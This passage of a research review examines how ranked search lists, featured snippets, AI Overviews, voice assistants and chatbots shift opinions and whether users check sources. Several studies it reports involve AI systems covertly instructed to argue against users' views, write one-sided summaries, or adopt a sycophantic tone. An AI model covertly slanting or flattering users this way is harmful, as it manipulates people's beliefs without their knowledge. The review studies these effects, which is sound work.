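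Epstein and colleagues attribute the effect largely to order, but their experiments cannot separate the two explanations because nearly everything on the first page of a biased list favoured the same side. In *The Answer Bot Effect*, participants who used the ordinary list opened about four results on average. Both explanations predict a shift in anyone who opened the top four results on an unmasked list, since all four favoured the same candidate.

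Draws and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of order by balancing the list overall. They gave 364 people with mild opinions ten results on one of five questions, such as whether zoos should exist, with five results in favor and five against. The most biased version listed all the results for one side before any for the other, while the least biased version mixed them. Participants had to spend at least two minutes with the results.

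About 70% of participants changed their opinion by at least one point on a seven-point scale, but the average size of the change did not differ significantly between the versions. The researchers calculated that the data were about 8.6 times as likely if the version made no difference as if it did. They concluded that order effects are unlikely to explain the search engine manipulation effect.

This main test has a weakness because it measured the size of each person's change but not its direction. Suppose with a mixed list, half the readers move up one point and half move down one point. If a biased list moved them all up one point, the average size of the change would still be one point, even though the order had changed which way many of them moved.

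When the researchers looked at the direction in which opinions changed, they found signs that order had an influence. With the most biased lists, opinions moved by an average of +0.50 when supporting pages came first and −0.17 when opposing pages came first. Of the pages people opened, 74% supported the proposition in the first case and 32% in the second. The more supporting pages people opened, the more their opinions tended to move toward support (a correlation of 0.34). Draws and colleagues had not planned these comparisons, so the results are weaker evidence than a planned test would provide, but they do suggest that order influences opinion by influencing what people read.

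The 77 participants who opened equal numbers of pages on each side allow a more direct comparison. An order effect should have drawn them towards whichever side ranked first, but the researchers found no difference. The group was too small to rule out a small effect, however, and the researchers did not record the order in which people opened the pages, so some may have read the lower-ranked side first.

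Two other results fit the exposure explanation. *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) introduces a score for how unevenly a ranking distributes different perspectives. The score helped predict how much opinions shifted when participants clicked at least one result, which suggests that the pages they opened played a part. The detailed warnings in the 2017 study also led people further down the list. Alternating the results doesn't help test the exposure explanation, because it balances both the order and what a typical reader sees.

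Epstein's group offers a different reason why people follow high-ranking results. Most searches are for simple facts, and the right answer usually comes first, so people learn to trust the top of the list and keep doing so when a question has no simple answer. To test this, Epstein, Lothringer and Zankich gave 551 American voters five factual questions to look up. The correct answer was always in the first result for one group, and could be anywhere except the first two results for the other. Both groups then researched political candidates, and the VMP was 34.6% in the first group and 17.1% in the second.

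The difference supports the idea that people learn to trust high ranks. But the analysis covered only the 355 people who answered all five questions correctly, and those who did so when the answers were harder to find may already have been more careful readers. Lower trust in the top results could also have led people to open other results, so this experiment too is compatible with an exposure effect.

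### Stance labels and longer searches

If exposure alone could change opinions, getting people to read more of the other side should work whatever they thought before. Wu, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People*, studied 203 people who already had strong opinions about atheism, school uniforms or intellectual property rights. One group saw plain results, another saw each result labeled "against", "neutral" or "in favor", and a third saw the labels along with highlighted words that explained them.

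The labels, with or without explanations, led people to open a more varied selection of results, but the researchers found no systematic change of opinion. Exposure may therefore influence people with firm views much less, though one short search is a weak test of beliefs as deep as religious ones. The labels would also be less reliable in practice, because a language model assigned them and the researchers used only results that it had classified correctly.

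Wang and Liu (2024), in *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search*, followed 1,321 people through three queries on a debated topic. Participants had to open at least three results for each query, and the researchers varied which of the three result lists were biased. Most of the change in opinion came with the first query, although some people still changed their views during the second or third. A second and third biased list may therefore each have less effect than the first, at least within one sitting.

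The timing of the biased lists also affected how far opinions moved among people who described themselves as less open to conflicting views. A pure exposure effect, in which only the overall mix of pages matters, would not produce this difference. The evidence so far suggests that ranking changes opinions mainly by influencing which pages people read, though what they read first may also have an effect.

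### What each explanation predicts without a list

Suppose someone asks whether zoos should exist and gets a generated answer with one paragraph in favour, followed by an equally strong one against. An order effect would draw readers towards whichever side comes first. If belief depends instead on the amount of exposure to each side, swapping the paragraphs should make little difference, but adding a second paragraph in favour should have an effect.

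If exposure explains the effect, a biased list is more likely to mislead hurried readers, who see only one side, than patient ones, who may reach the other side further down. A generated answer gives both readers the same mix, so the hurried reader is better off than with the list if that mix is balanced. If it is one-sided, even a patient reader has to open the links or search again to find the other side, and a warning would have to prompt one of those steps to work as the warnings did in 2017.

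If people have learned to trust whatever comes first on a results page, they could also trust a generated answer placed there. The same answer should then persuade more people at the top of the page than lower down.

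## Does a single answer change beliefs more than a list does?

Researchers can test the effect of a slanted answer in two ways. They can add it to an unchanged list of search results, which measures how much the answer adds to the list's effect. Or they can show some people a slanted list and others an answer with the same slant, which measures the effect of replacing a list with an answer. Nearly all the experiments so far have added an answer to a list. They show that a single answer can persuade people, but not that it persuades them more than a list would.

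### Featured snippets

Before generated answers existed, researchers ran such experiments with featured snippets. Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler (2022), in *Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users' Credibility Judgements*, asked 96 people in the UK four medical questions that most people are unsure about, such as whether melatonin helps with jet lag. They took the correct answers from Cochrane reviews, which combine the clinical evidence on a treatment. Participants answered each question, looked at a results page whose links they could not open, and answered again. One version of the page had ten ordinary results. In the others, the first result was a snippet that was correct, incorrect, or opposed to the participant's first answer.

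| Top of the page | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary result | 69.8% | 65.6% |
| Correct snippet | 60.4% | 75.0% |
| Incorrect snippet | 62.5% | 32.3% |
| Snippet opposed to the person's first answer | 60.4% | 54.2% |

The incorrect snippet roughly halved the share of correct answers, even though the page had as many correct results as incorrect ones. People's certainty also rose from 3.4 to 4.9 on a seven-point scale. They spent about a minute and a half on the page with or without a snippet, but they had to rate every result, so a snippet could save them little time.

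The paper's statistical tests make these results look more certain than they are. A net change of 29 people out of 96 cannot produce the published test statistic of 226, so the tests appear to count each person's answer ten times, once for every result on the page. If each person is counted once, the damage from incorrect snippets is still far too large to be due to chance. The benefit of correct snippets is probably real, but the small falls in the other two rows could easily be due to chance.

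The last row understates how many people switched answers, because an opposing snippet pushes people who were right towards the wrong answer and people who were wrong towards the right one. The published statistics imply that about 52 of the 96 participants switched after seeing such a snippet, compared with 24 after the ordinary list.

Incorrect snippets may also have had a larger effect than correct ones because participants found them more credible, rating them 8.5 on average on an 11-point scale, against 6.8 for the correct ones. Each question had only one snippet of each kind, so the difference in ratings may just reflect how those particular extracts were written.

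Many disputed questions, unlike these medical ones, have no correct answer. For *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes* (2023), Bink, Schwarz and colleagues recruited 182 people with mild or neutral views on school uniforms, intellectual property rights or whether obesity is a disease. The snippet took one side, and the results below it alternated between both sides. Participants could open the pages this time, but only 17.6% opened any. On a seven-point scale, attitudes moved by an average of +0.55 when the snippet was in favour and −0.28 when it was against.

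The gap between those two figures is 0.83 points. Using the same scale and people with similarly mild views, Draws and colleagues found a gap of 0.67 points between lists that put all supporting results first and lists that put all opposing results first. The topics and procedures differed, so the comparison does not show that snippets have a stronger effect than result order. Still, one highlighted extract above a mixed list seems to have had about as much influence as sorting all the results by side. Some of that influence may come from the extract's position at the top rather than its format. The two effects can't be separated here, because every participant saw a snippet and nobody saw the same extract as an ordinary top result.

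The snippets also seem to have given people arguments. Bink and colleagues sorted arguments into seven types, such as moral, economic and practical. Of 99 people who had not already used the snippet's type of argument, 32 did so afterwards. They compare this with the one in seven expected by chance, but that figure is right only if all seven types are equally common. People discussing school uniforms may think of fairness unprompted, so a group without a snippet would have been a better comparison.

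### Answer boxes and spoken answers

In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein's group tested answers about politicians using the mock search engine from its earlier experiments. In the first experiment, 421 Americans saw a slanted list of search results about Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott. Half of them also saw a box above the list with an answer that had the same slant, such as "Julia Gillard is the better candidate."

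The box reduced the number of results people opened from 4.25 to 3.35. Average search time fell from 254 to 240 seconds, a drop that could easily be due to chance, although answer boxes can reduce search times according to the paper's abstract. The box made no significant difference to voting preferences.

The second experiment, with 177 people, put a slanted box above a list that alternated between the candidates. The third used a simulated voice assistant called Dyslexa instead of a results page. Its 1,138 participants chose one, four or six questions about Australia's 2019 election from a list of ten, and Dyslexa answered them aloud.

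The table gives the percentage rise in the favoured candidate's supporters (VMP) and the average movement towards that candidate on a scale from −5 to +5. It leaves out groups that heard one answer favouring the other side.

| What people saw or heard | People | VMP | Movement on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted list | 208 | 44.1% | 1.96 |
| Slanted list and matching box | 213 | 48.7% | 1.89 |
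| Balanced list and slanted box | 119 | 38.6% | 0.89 |
| One slanted spoken answer | 142 | 43.8% | 1.09 |
| Four slanted spoken answers | 153 | 59.5% | 2.42 |
| Six slanted spoken answers | 145 | 65.8% | 2.46 |

A slanted box above a balanced list had nearly as high a VMP as a slanted list, but it moved people less than half as far on the voting scale. The box contained very little information, and it did not significantly change how much people liked or trusted the candidates. It may have changed whom people picked when they had to choose, without giving them a strong preference.

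The rows for the slanted list and the slanted box come from separate experiments, so differences between the two samples could have affected the result. But both experiments used the same candidates and procedure, which makes this one of the closest available comparisons between a slanted list and a slanted answer, and the list had the larger effect.

Hearing several spoken answers influenced people more than hearing one. One answer moved people by 1.09 points and four moved them by 2.42. The slanted list moved them by 1.96, and people opened about four pages from it. This fits the exposure explanation of the search engine manipulation effect. But the candidates were different, and the spoken answers used facts likely to appeal to Americans. In one answer, the favoured candidate wanted closer ties with the United States while the opponent wanted more trade with Russia and China.

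Noticing the slant may also help people resist a slanted answer, though not a slanted list. When the box appeared above a balanced list, VMP was 12.5% among people who noticed the slant and 44.4% among those who didn't. The difference was similar with four spoken answers but almost absent with six. These groups were small, and the people who noticed may have differed from the rest in other ways.

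### AI summaries above an unchanged list

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested the format that Google now uses. They showed 2,004 US adults a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had twelve results in random order. Four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. About 400 people saw only these results. The others also saw a summary of about 100 words, headed "AI Overview", at the top or in the middle of the page.

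The researchers instructed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write the summaries from the headlines and extracts of those same results and to mention only benefits or only harms. The summaries therefore gave people no new information, and reading time did not differ significantly between pages with and without one.

Attitudes still moved towards the side the summary presented. Compared with people who saw no summary, those who read about benefits were 0.38 points more favourable on a six-point scale, and those who read about harms were 0.40 points less favourable. Both differences are about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to ahead of roughly 60% of it.

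Summaries about harms also affected what people intended to do, by 0.21 standard deviations, and which policies they supported, by 0.23. Summaries about benefits had no clear effect on either. Warnings may therefore be more persuasive on practical questions, but the differences between the two kinds of summary were not statistically significant.

Placement affected attitudes but not intentions or policy views. Moving a summary from the middle of the page to the top increased its effect by 0.26 points if it was about harms and by 0.15 points if it was about benefits, though the increase for benefits was not significant on its own. These figures imply that a summary in the middle had between half and two-thirds of the influence it had at the top. This fits the idea that people have learned to trust whatever comes first, but people who skimmed the page may also have been less likely to read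 a summary lower down.

The experiment isolates the effect of adding a one-sided summary to a balanced list, but not the effect of each feature of the summary. The summary repeated one side's claims, was easier to read than twelve extracts, and carried an AI label, and any of these could have persuaded people. The experiment also had no balanced summary for comparison. A model that wasn't instructed to take one side might have described both benefits and harms, so the effect of a typical overview may differ from the one measured here. Participants also could not check the claims by choosing a query or opening a link.

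Summaries about benefits had less effect on the attitudes and intentions of people who were more familiar with the topic, but familiarity made little difference to how much summaries about harms affected attitudes. People who trusted AI more were generally easier to persuade. But Xu, Dash and colleagues asked about familiarity and trust only after showing the page, so finding a summary convincing could have led some people to report more trust in AI.

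*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), a preprint from August, reports the opposite result for trust. Participants used an AI-supported search tool to learn about ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. The tool gave information either for or against this voting method, in a neutral or highly sycophantic (flattering or agreeable) tone.

The slant of the information strongly affected attitudes to ranked-choice voting, and sycophancy had a smaller, separate effect. People who already trusted AI were less susceptible to the slant, while those who assumed that machines are more objective than people (the "machine heuristic") were more susceptible. Experienced users may trust AI in general while knowing that it can be wrong, which would reconcile the two findings on trust, but neither experiment tested this. The preprint separates the effect of content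 from that of tone, but all its participants used the AI tool, so it offers no comparison with a list.

Many people have no firm view on ranked-choice voting, but *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) found that slanted answers can also influence people whose party loyalties conflict with the slant. Participants discussed political topics with either a biased or a neutral chatbot. The opinions and budget decisions of those who used a biased chatbot moved towards its bias, whichever party they supported. The comparison with the neutral chatbot isolates the effect of slant within a conversation.

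An answer's style, as well as the position it takes, affects how much it changes beliefs. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people rated factual claims and opinions from 0% to 100%, read an AI response and rated them again. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Very confident responses also moved people along the scale but led fewer to switch sides. Sometimes people moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misunderstood that position. Two answers with the same slant can therefore differ in influence, which makes it harder to compare answers with lists in general.

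### Replacing an equally slanted list

A fair test of replacing a list with a single answer would base both on the same pages, say seven in favour of a proposal and three against. Some people would search the list as they normally do, and others would read an answer that weighted the two sides seven to three. No experiment seems to have done this cleanly.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *From SERPs to Sound*. They analysed data from 483 Americans who used a results page and an AI-generated podcast on the same topic, in either order. The page and the podcast were each slanted in favour, slanted against or balanced. The researchers measured attitudes before, between and after the two, so people who had so far seen only the list can be compared with people who had heard only the podcast.

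At that point, a supporting podcast had moved attitudes 0.64 points further in favour than a balanced podcast, on a seven-point scale. An opposing podcast had moved them 0.44 points further against, which was not a significant difference. Neither slanted list differed significantly from a balanced list in its effect on attitudes, and the small differences were in the opposite direction to the slant. The interaction between medium and slant was not significant at this stage, so these results don't establish that slant had a larger effect in podcasts than in lists.

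The podcast was also more slanted than the list. It concentrated on sources from one side, whereas even a slanted list had five results on each side and only put one side first. The list also came with an AI overview of all ten results, so it was not a list alone. A podcast that gave both sides equal time but put one side first would have been a closer match.

The paper's main claim, that people who heard the podcast first changed their attitudes more, is also doubtful. It relies on a coefficient that, in the researchers' model, measures a difference in attitudes before anyone had heard or read anything. Wang and colleagues also cite a preliminary study that found no significant difference between the two media.

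*Search or Chat?* (2026) assigns some people to a search engine and others to a chatbot on the same debated topics, but each tool produces its own content. If the chatbot's users ended up with different opinions, the reason could be the content of the chatbot's answers rather than the single-answer format.

### Slanted answers in everyday use

All these experiments showed people a slanted answer and measured their views soon afterwards. They do not show how often people would encounter such an answer in ordinary life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot with web search and other common features and recruited registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups.

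For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could do so only when the topic fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, but at the end, one of these groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

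The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point after the covert persuasion, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and by 21 points after the open conversation.

One reason for the gap is that the covert message often didn't reach participants. Basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered it, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics for everyone. Even then, 40% never encountered it. Participants were paid to hold at least ten conversations a week, which probably gave the topic more chances to come up than normal use would.

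The rarity of the covert message explains only part of the gap. After adjusting for people who never received the message, the researchers estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People whose earlier conversations suggested more openings for the argument heard it more often but were no more persuaded. When basic income came up, the covert chatbot typically devoted about 54 words to it, usually as an aside, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while the covert message's effect had often had weeks to fade.

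Search differs from this because the user chooses the topic. Someone who types "should there be a universal basic income" has asked for an answer, so the system doesn't have to wait for a chance to raise the subject. A smaller experiment within the same study is therefore a better guide to search. In the third week, before the main experiment began, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented a favourable view of it to some and a balanced view to others.

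The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight covert weeks and not far below what Xu, Dash and colleagues found for AI summaries. Three weeks later, the effect was still 0.101 standard deviations. This is unusually good evidence that a slanted answer on a topic the user is asking about can have a lasting effect, though participants discussed social media because the researchers paid them to.

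How much this matters for politics depends on how often people ask political questions. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, for the last week of September 2026. About 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues more broadly. These figures are for a chatbot, and people may ask a search engine different questions. People who ask political questions may also follow politics closely and so be harder to persuade.

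Users in the covert group were also slightly more likely to feel that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it, although they did not use it significantly less during the experiment. These reactions could discourage a company from deliberately slanting its answers.

The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, and they warn that drawing on biased sources could have a larger effect. A generated search answer can pick up that kind of bias from the pages it uses.

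## Do people open and check the sources behind a generated answer?

A reader who suspects a slant in a generated answer can open the pages behind it, but few do. Low click counts alone don't prove that AI Overviews discourage reading, because Google shows them mostly for questions, which people may often resolve without clicking anyway. To find out, researchers need to compare searches of the same kind with and without an overview.

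### An experiment that hid AI Overviews

Agarwal and Sen ran such an experiment in early 2026, using the Chrome extension they also used to estimate how often overviews appear. They randomly assigned 1,065 US participants to three groups for two weeks. One group of 396 used Google as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the results up to fill the space. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched.

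The researchers could tell when Google would have shown an overview, even when the extension hid it, so they could compare similar searches with and without one. PPC Land, a marketing news site, published these figures from the June revision of the paper.

| Searches for which Google produced an overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside sites per search, without advertisements | 0.37 | 0.62 |
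| Searches with no such click | 73% | 54% |

Agarwal (2026), in *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience*, summarises this as a 39.8% fall in clicks and a 34.5% rise in zero-click searches, in which the user opens no link. Both percentages are relative to the page without an overview, so hiding the overview raises clicks by about two-thirds. In absolute terms, an overview leads to 19 more zero-click searches in every hundred.

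The overviews almost certainly caused the difference. Clicks hardly differed between the two groups on searches for which Google produced no overview, and over 95% of participants in both groups either noticed no change to their results or weren't sure. When the researchers swapped the groups after two weeks, clicks rose among people who lost the overviews and fell among those who gained them, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*. Sen told Seufert, in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, that about 60% of participants kept the extension after the first two weeks.

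Many of the lost clicks would have gone to the first result. In the April draft, people clicked it 0.12 times per search when an overview appeared above the results and 0.23 times when the extension hid that overview. The difference accounts for about two-fifths of the clicks lost to overviews in that position. People who would have clicked whatever came first now find text there that they can read without clicking. Overviews further down the page made no difference to clicks, but Google chooses where to put them and may place them lower for some kinds of query than for others.

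Hiding the overview clearly increased clicks in informational searches, by 0.26 per search. The effect was unclear for searches aimed at a particular website or a purchase, but the sample contained fewer of those.

These averages also give an idea of how much comparison between pages the overviews displaced. With the overview hidden, people clicked in 46% of searches and averaged 0.62 clicks per search, or about 1.35 clicks per search with at least one click. With the overview shown, the equivalent figure is about 1.37 (0.37/0.27). Averages this close to one mean that, with or without an overview, people clicked only once in well over half of the searches where they clicked at all. An overview therefore probably replaced a visit to one page more often than a comparison of several.

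### How often people open the cited pages

Those totals include clicks anywhere on the results page. Chapekis and colleagues used Pew's browsing data from March 2025 to measure clicks on cited sources separately. People clicked a source cited in the overview on about 1% of visits to pages with an overview. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview.

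They also ended their browsing session more often after a page with an overview (26% of visits) than after a page without one (16%). "Ending" meant leaving the browser for at least five seconds, so these people could have been satisfied, given up or switched to another app.

The 1% figure is approximate. The Pew researchers collected the results pages in April, up to six weeks after the original searches, and counted only the first three links in each overview, so they would have missed clicks on any others. But they identified clicks by matching the address a person visited next, so they may have counted some clicks on ordinary results as clicks on an overview that cited the same page.

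In the field experiment, Agarwal and Sen found that about 8% of clicks went to links inside overviews. If this means 8% of the clicks on pages with an overview, people opened a cited source about three times per hundred searches that showed one, which is rare but more often than Pew found.

The two studies also differ in how often people clicked. Pew recorded only the next page after each visit to Google, while the experiment followed active desktop users and counted every click. But the relative effects are similar, with a drop of 47% in Pew's data (from 15% to 8%) and 40% in the experiment. PPC Land reports that Google dismissed the Pew findings, citing "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". Chapekis and colleagues still found the difference after adjusting for the wording of queries and the habits of individual users, and the experiment's random assignment addresses the objection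 better than statistical adjustment can.

### Are the remaining clicks worth more?

Liz Reid, a vice president at Google responsible for Search, has called clicks from AI Overviews "higher-quality clicks". Reid has also said overviews reduce "bounce clicks", visits that end almost at once, but Google has not released data to support this.

Overviews do not seem to have removed mainly low-quality visits. About 18% of visits ended within ten seconds, both among people with overviews and among people without them. The extra clicks among people without overviews made up about 40% of that group's total on the affected searches, so if they had been worse than the rest, they would have lowered the group's average noticeably. If half of the extra visits had ended within ten seconds, for example, the group's share of such short visits would have been about 31%. In both groups, about four in ten clicks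 that opened in the same tab led back to the results page, and time spent on the page did not differ significantly.

This is good evidence against the general claim. Sen acknowledged to Seufert that Google may be measuring something else, such as purchases, which the researchers could not observe. There were also too few clicks on links inside the overviews to analyse separately.

None of these measures shows whether people were checking anything. Someone may need only ten seconds to see that a page recommending magnesium belongs to a supplement shop, or may read it for ten minutes without noticing.

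### Why the AI Mode results are tentative

People who stayed in AI Mode clicked outside links 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.53 for people who used Google as usual. Both figures cover all searches, including those that would not have had an overview. The AI Mode group was also less satisfied, by 1.14 points on a five-point scale.

Many others uninstalled the extension or bypassed it with another that restored a plain list of links, so those who remained were no longer a random sample. The people who most disliked AI Mode probably left first, so its true effect on satisfaction could be worse than the survey found. If those who left were also the keenest to open web pages, the comparison exaggerates the fall in clicks.

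A counting problem has the opposite effect. Agarwal and Sen treated a whole AI Mode conversation as one search and counted all of its clicks together. Someone who asked four questions and opened one page would score one click per search in AI Mode, but 0.25 on ordinary Google. They had noted in their registered plan for the experiment, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), that comparisons with AI Mode would need more aggregation.

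The extension also forced people to use AI Mode for every search, even when they only wanted a particular website, so the results may not apply to people who choose AI Mode for questions that suit it.

### What links do for people who don't click them

A link can reassure a reader who never opens it by suggesting that someone could check the claim. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested this with 4,927 US adults in spring 2024. Each participant rated nine Google-generated answers to questions such as whether gun control leads to more or less crime. The text of each answer was the same for everyone, but only some people saw clickable references. Li and Aral averaged ratings of accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness into one trust score from 1 to 7.

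References raised trust by 0.091 points and willingness to share the answer by 0.121 points. In a random selection of answers, Li and Aral replaced one reference with a broken, invalid or invented one. This lowered trust by only 0.021 points, which was not statistically significant.

The increase in trust is small, and the test of invalid links was mild. Li and Aral changed only one reference in each altered answer, and they changed nothing for two of the nine questions because Google's original answers already cited invented references. People seem to have responded more to the presence of links than to where the links led, but they might have reacted differently to an answer with only dead links.

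References had a larger effect on people without a college degree. That could be a problem if these readers are also less likely to check them, which the experiment does not establish. Coloured highlighting, which marked statements with supporting or conflicting evidence online, lowered trust by 0.157 points. Readers could see the highlighting without clicking, but they would have to open a link to find out that it was bad.

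Li and Aral also found that people who trusted the generated answers more clicked more but spent less time on each question. A click is therefore not a reliable sign of scepticism. Some people may open a source because they already like the answer and want to read more.

A missing click does not always mean that someone ignored the source. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) describes a user study of chatbots in which people hovered over references more often than they clicked them. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Hovering can bring up a small preview, which may be enough to recognise a publisher, but it does not appear in a record of visited pages. Users were highly satisfied even with systems whose references were less accurate, such as Alibaba's Qwen.

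### Do search results help people spot fabrications?

Checking does not always improve people's judgement. In experiments by Aslett and colleagues, searching made people more likely to believe false news. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, found that checking worked better for answers written by language models.

In one study, 560 Americans each rated the accuracy of nine answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Three answers were accurate, three contained a minor fabrication and three contained a major one. Some participants saw only the answers, while others also saw screenshots of Google's top three results for each question. A third group had to search for themselves, starting from a query already in the search box, and upload a screenshot of what they found.

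| What participants had | Accurate answers | Minor fabrications | Major fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Answer and top three results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Answer and their own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Search results made people more doubtful about fabricated answers, whether or not they had run the search themselves. People rated accurate answers 0.97 points higher than major fabrications when they saw only the answer, 1.34 points higher when they were also given search results, and 1.53 points higher when they searched for themselves.

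Accurate answers got higher ratings only when people searched for themselves. The quality of the results doesn't explain this, since about 91% of them contained a correct answer in both groups. Nahar and colleagues suspect that people discount evidence a system presents in support of its own answer, but accept evidence that contradicts the answer.

The quality of the search results probably explains much of the contrast with the false-news experiments, in which many people who looked up a false article found an unreliable site. Checking seems to help when the search returns good pages. Even then, people in this experiment rated minor fabrications at about 3.4, on the accurate side of the scale.

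An overview's links may help less than these search results did. Google picks the links to support the text, so they are less likely to lead to a page that contradicts it. Participants were also either shown search results or required to find some, so the experiment provides little evidence of how many people would look unprompted.

Still, people who saw the screenshots were better at judging the answers, even without opening any pages. Someone who reads a few of the extracts below an overview but clicks nothing has also done some checking, and a count of clicks would miss it.

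Companies may have little incentive to encourage users to check sources. Participants who had search results rated the language model about 3.3 out of 5 overall, compared with 3.55 from those who saw only its answers.

### Satisfied, misled or never going to check

A browser log doesn't show why someone opened none of the sources. They may have been satisfied with a good answer, trusted a bad one, or never intended to check.

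In the field experiment, 73 of every 100 searches with an overview ended without a click, compared with 54 of every 100 when the extension hid the overview. If overviews only ever discourage clicks, about three-quarters of the zero-click searches with an overview would have had no click anyway. Some of these people probably found what they needed in an extract, while others gave up or tried a different query, so not all of them were indifferent to sources.

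In the other 19 searches, the overview replaced a visit to at least one page. People would probably have made most of these visits to find an answer rather than to check one. With a list of results, they often had to open a source to get their answer, so they saw who published it even if they didn't care. An overview already gives them an answer, so opening a source becomes an extra task.

In the survey at the end of the experiment, participants rated their satisfaction, the quality of information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5, with or without overviews, which fits the idea that people were satisfied. Agarwal suggested to Seufert that people use an overview when it is at the top of the page, but are just as happy with links when it is gone. He also conceded that a survey after two weeks could miss small gains in convenience. The low scores for AI Mode at least show that the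 survey could detect a large difference.

Asking people right after each search would be a more sensitive test. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) describes this kind of data, which pairs records of what people did on the page with their ratings of the overview.

But even a rating on the spot could not separate satisfaction from misplaced trust, because someone who believes a wrong answer may be satisfied with it. Researchers would also need to know whether each answer was right, which was not measured in either the Pew study or the field experiment. Participants' attitudes to AI provide only weak evidence. In the April draft, hiding overviews added about 0.28 clicks per search among people who were comfortable with AI tools, and 0.15 among the rest. The corresponding difference in effect between people with more and less trust in AI was smaller and could be due to chance.

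Listening to people as they search gives a better idea of their motives. For *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews* (Wardle, Urbani and Wang, 2025), 27 people thought aloud in 2024 while they researched health questions, including whether the plant St John's wort is effective against depression. About a third commented on AI Overviews, and most of those who read them had doubts. Five said they skipped them, including one who remembered Google's AI advising people to eat rocks. Nobody reported ending a search at the overview.

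This is very different from the Pew data, in which people ended their session after a quarter of the pages with an overview. Here, an interviewer asked participants in person whether they trusted what they read, which would encourage almost anyone to look further. Participants also said they checked more carefully when a health problem was serious. The researchers had recruited participants through loose personal connections, and three-quarters of them had a degree. Many complained that the overviews gave no sources. Google has since added links, and Li and Aral's results suggest that links would have reassured some of them.

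The interviews also suggest that people sometimes use an answer without trusting it. Fifteen of the 27 participants used information from AI tools to guide further searches, and many of the group doubted those tools. People like this may not open an overview's links because they regard the answer as provisional and plan to look elsewhere.

About half said they were more inclined to trust information that matched what they had already seen or heard. But an AI Overview's agreement with the search results below it is only weak confirmation, because the overview draws partly on those results.

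## Do people end up better or worse informed?

People who read a generated answer without opening its sources may still learn as much as they would from a list of search results. Experiments that test people afterwards show little difference in simple factual beliefs. The differences are larger when people have to apply what they learned or when the answer contains a mistake.

### Factual beliefs

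Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, tested whether chatbots leave voters misinformed. Their 2,858 UK participants rated 16 statements, half true and half false, about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). Each person then researched two of the four topics and rated all the statements again. The other two topics showed how much the ratings changed without research.

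In the main experiment, 1,147 people used either a search engine or a chatbot running GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral. Their research raised belief in true statements and lowered belief in false ones, by about the same amount with either tool. Chatbot users took 17.9 minutes on average, compared with 19.8 for search engine users. In separate trials with the other 1,711 people, telling GPT-4o to persuade or flatter its users made no measurable difference to these beliefs, although slanted answers have shifted attitudes in other experiments.

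The claim that the tools work equally well is a little too strong. In Luettgau and colleagues' statistical model, researching a topic widened the gap between true and false statements by 0.26, and the tools differed by only 0.02. But the 95% interval for that difference runs from −0.09 to 0.13, so the chatbots' advantage or disadvantage could be a third or more of the learning effect. Luettgau and colleagues count the tools as equivalent because this interval encloses the range they had defined as negligible, −0.05 to 0.05, but equivalence requires the interval to fit inside that range. The data do rule out the main fear, that researching a topic with these chatbots would leave people worse informed than before.

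In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey report similar results from two nationally representative US survey experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help. They learned about as much as people who used Google and were about as confident in what they had learned, but they understood the material better.

These subjects are all heavily covered, so a search engine can find plenty of reliable pages on them, and a model has probably seen many of those pages in training. Neither study tested a data void like the one around "engineered famine". The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a summary of the British trials, warns that later model releases could produce different patterns.

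### Finding facts in an official guide

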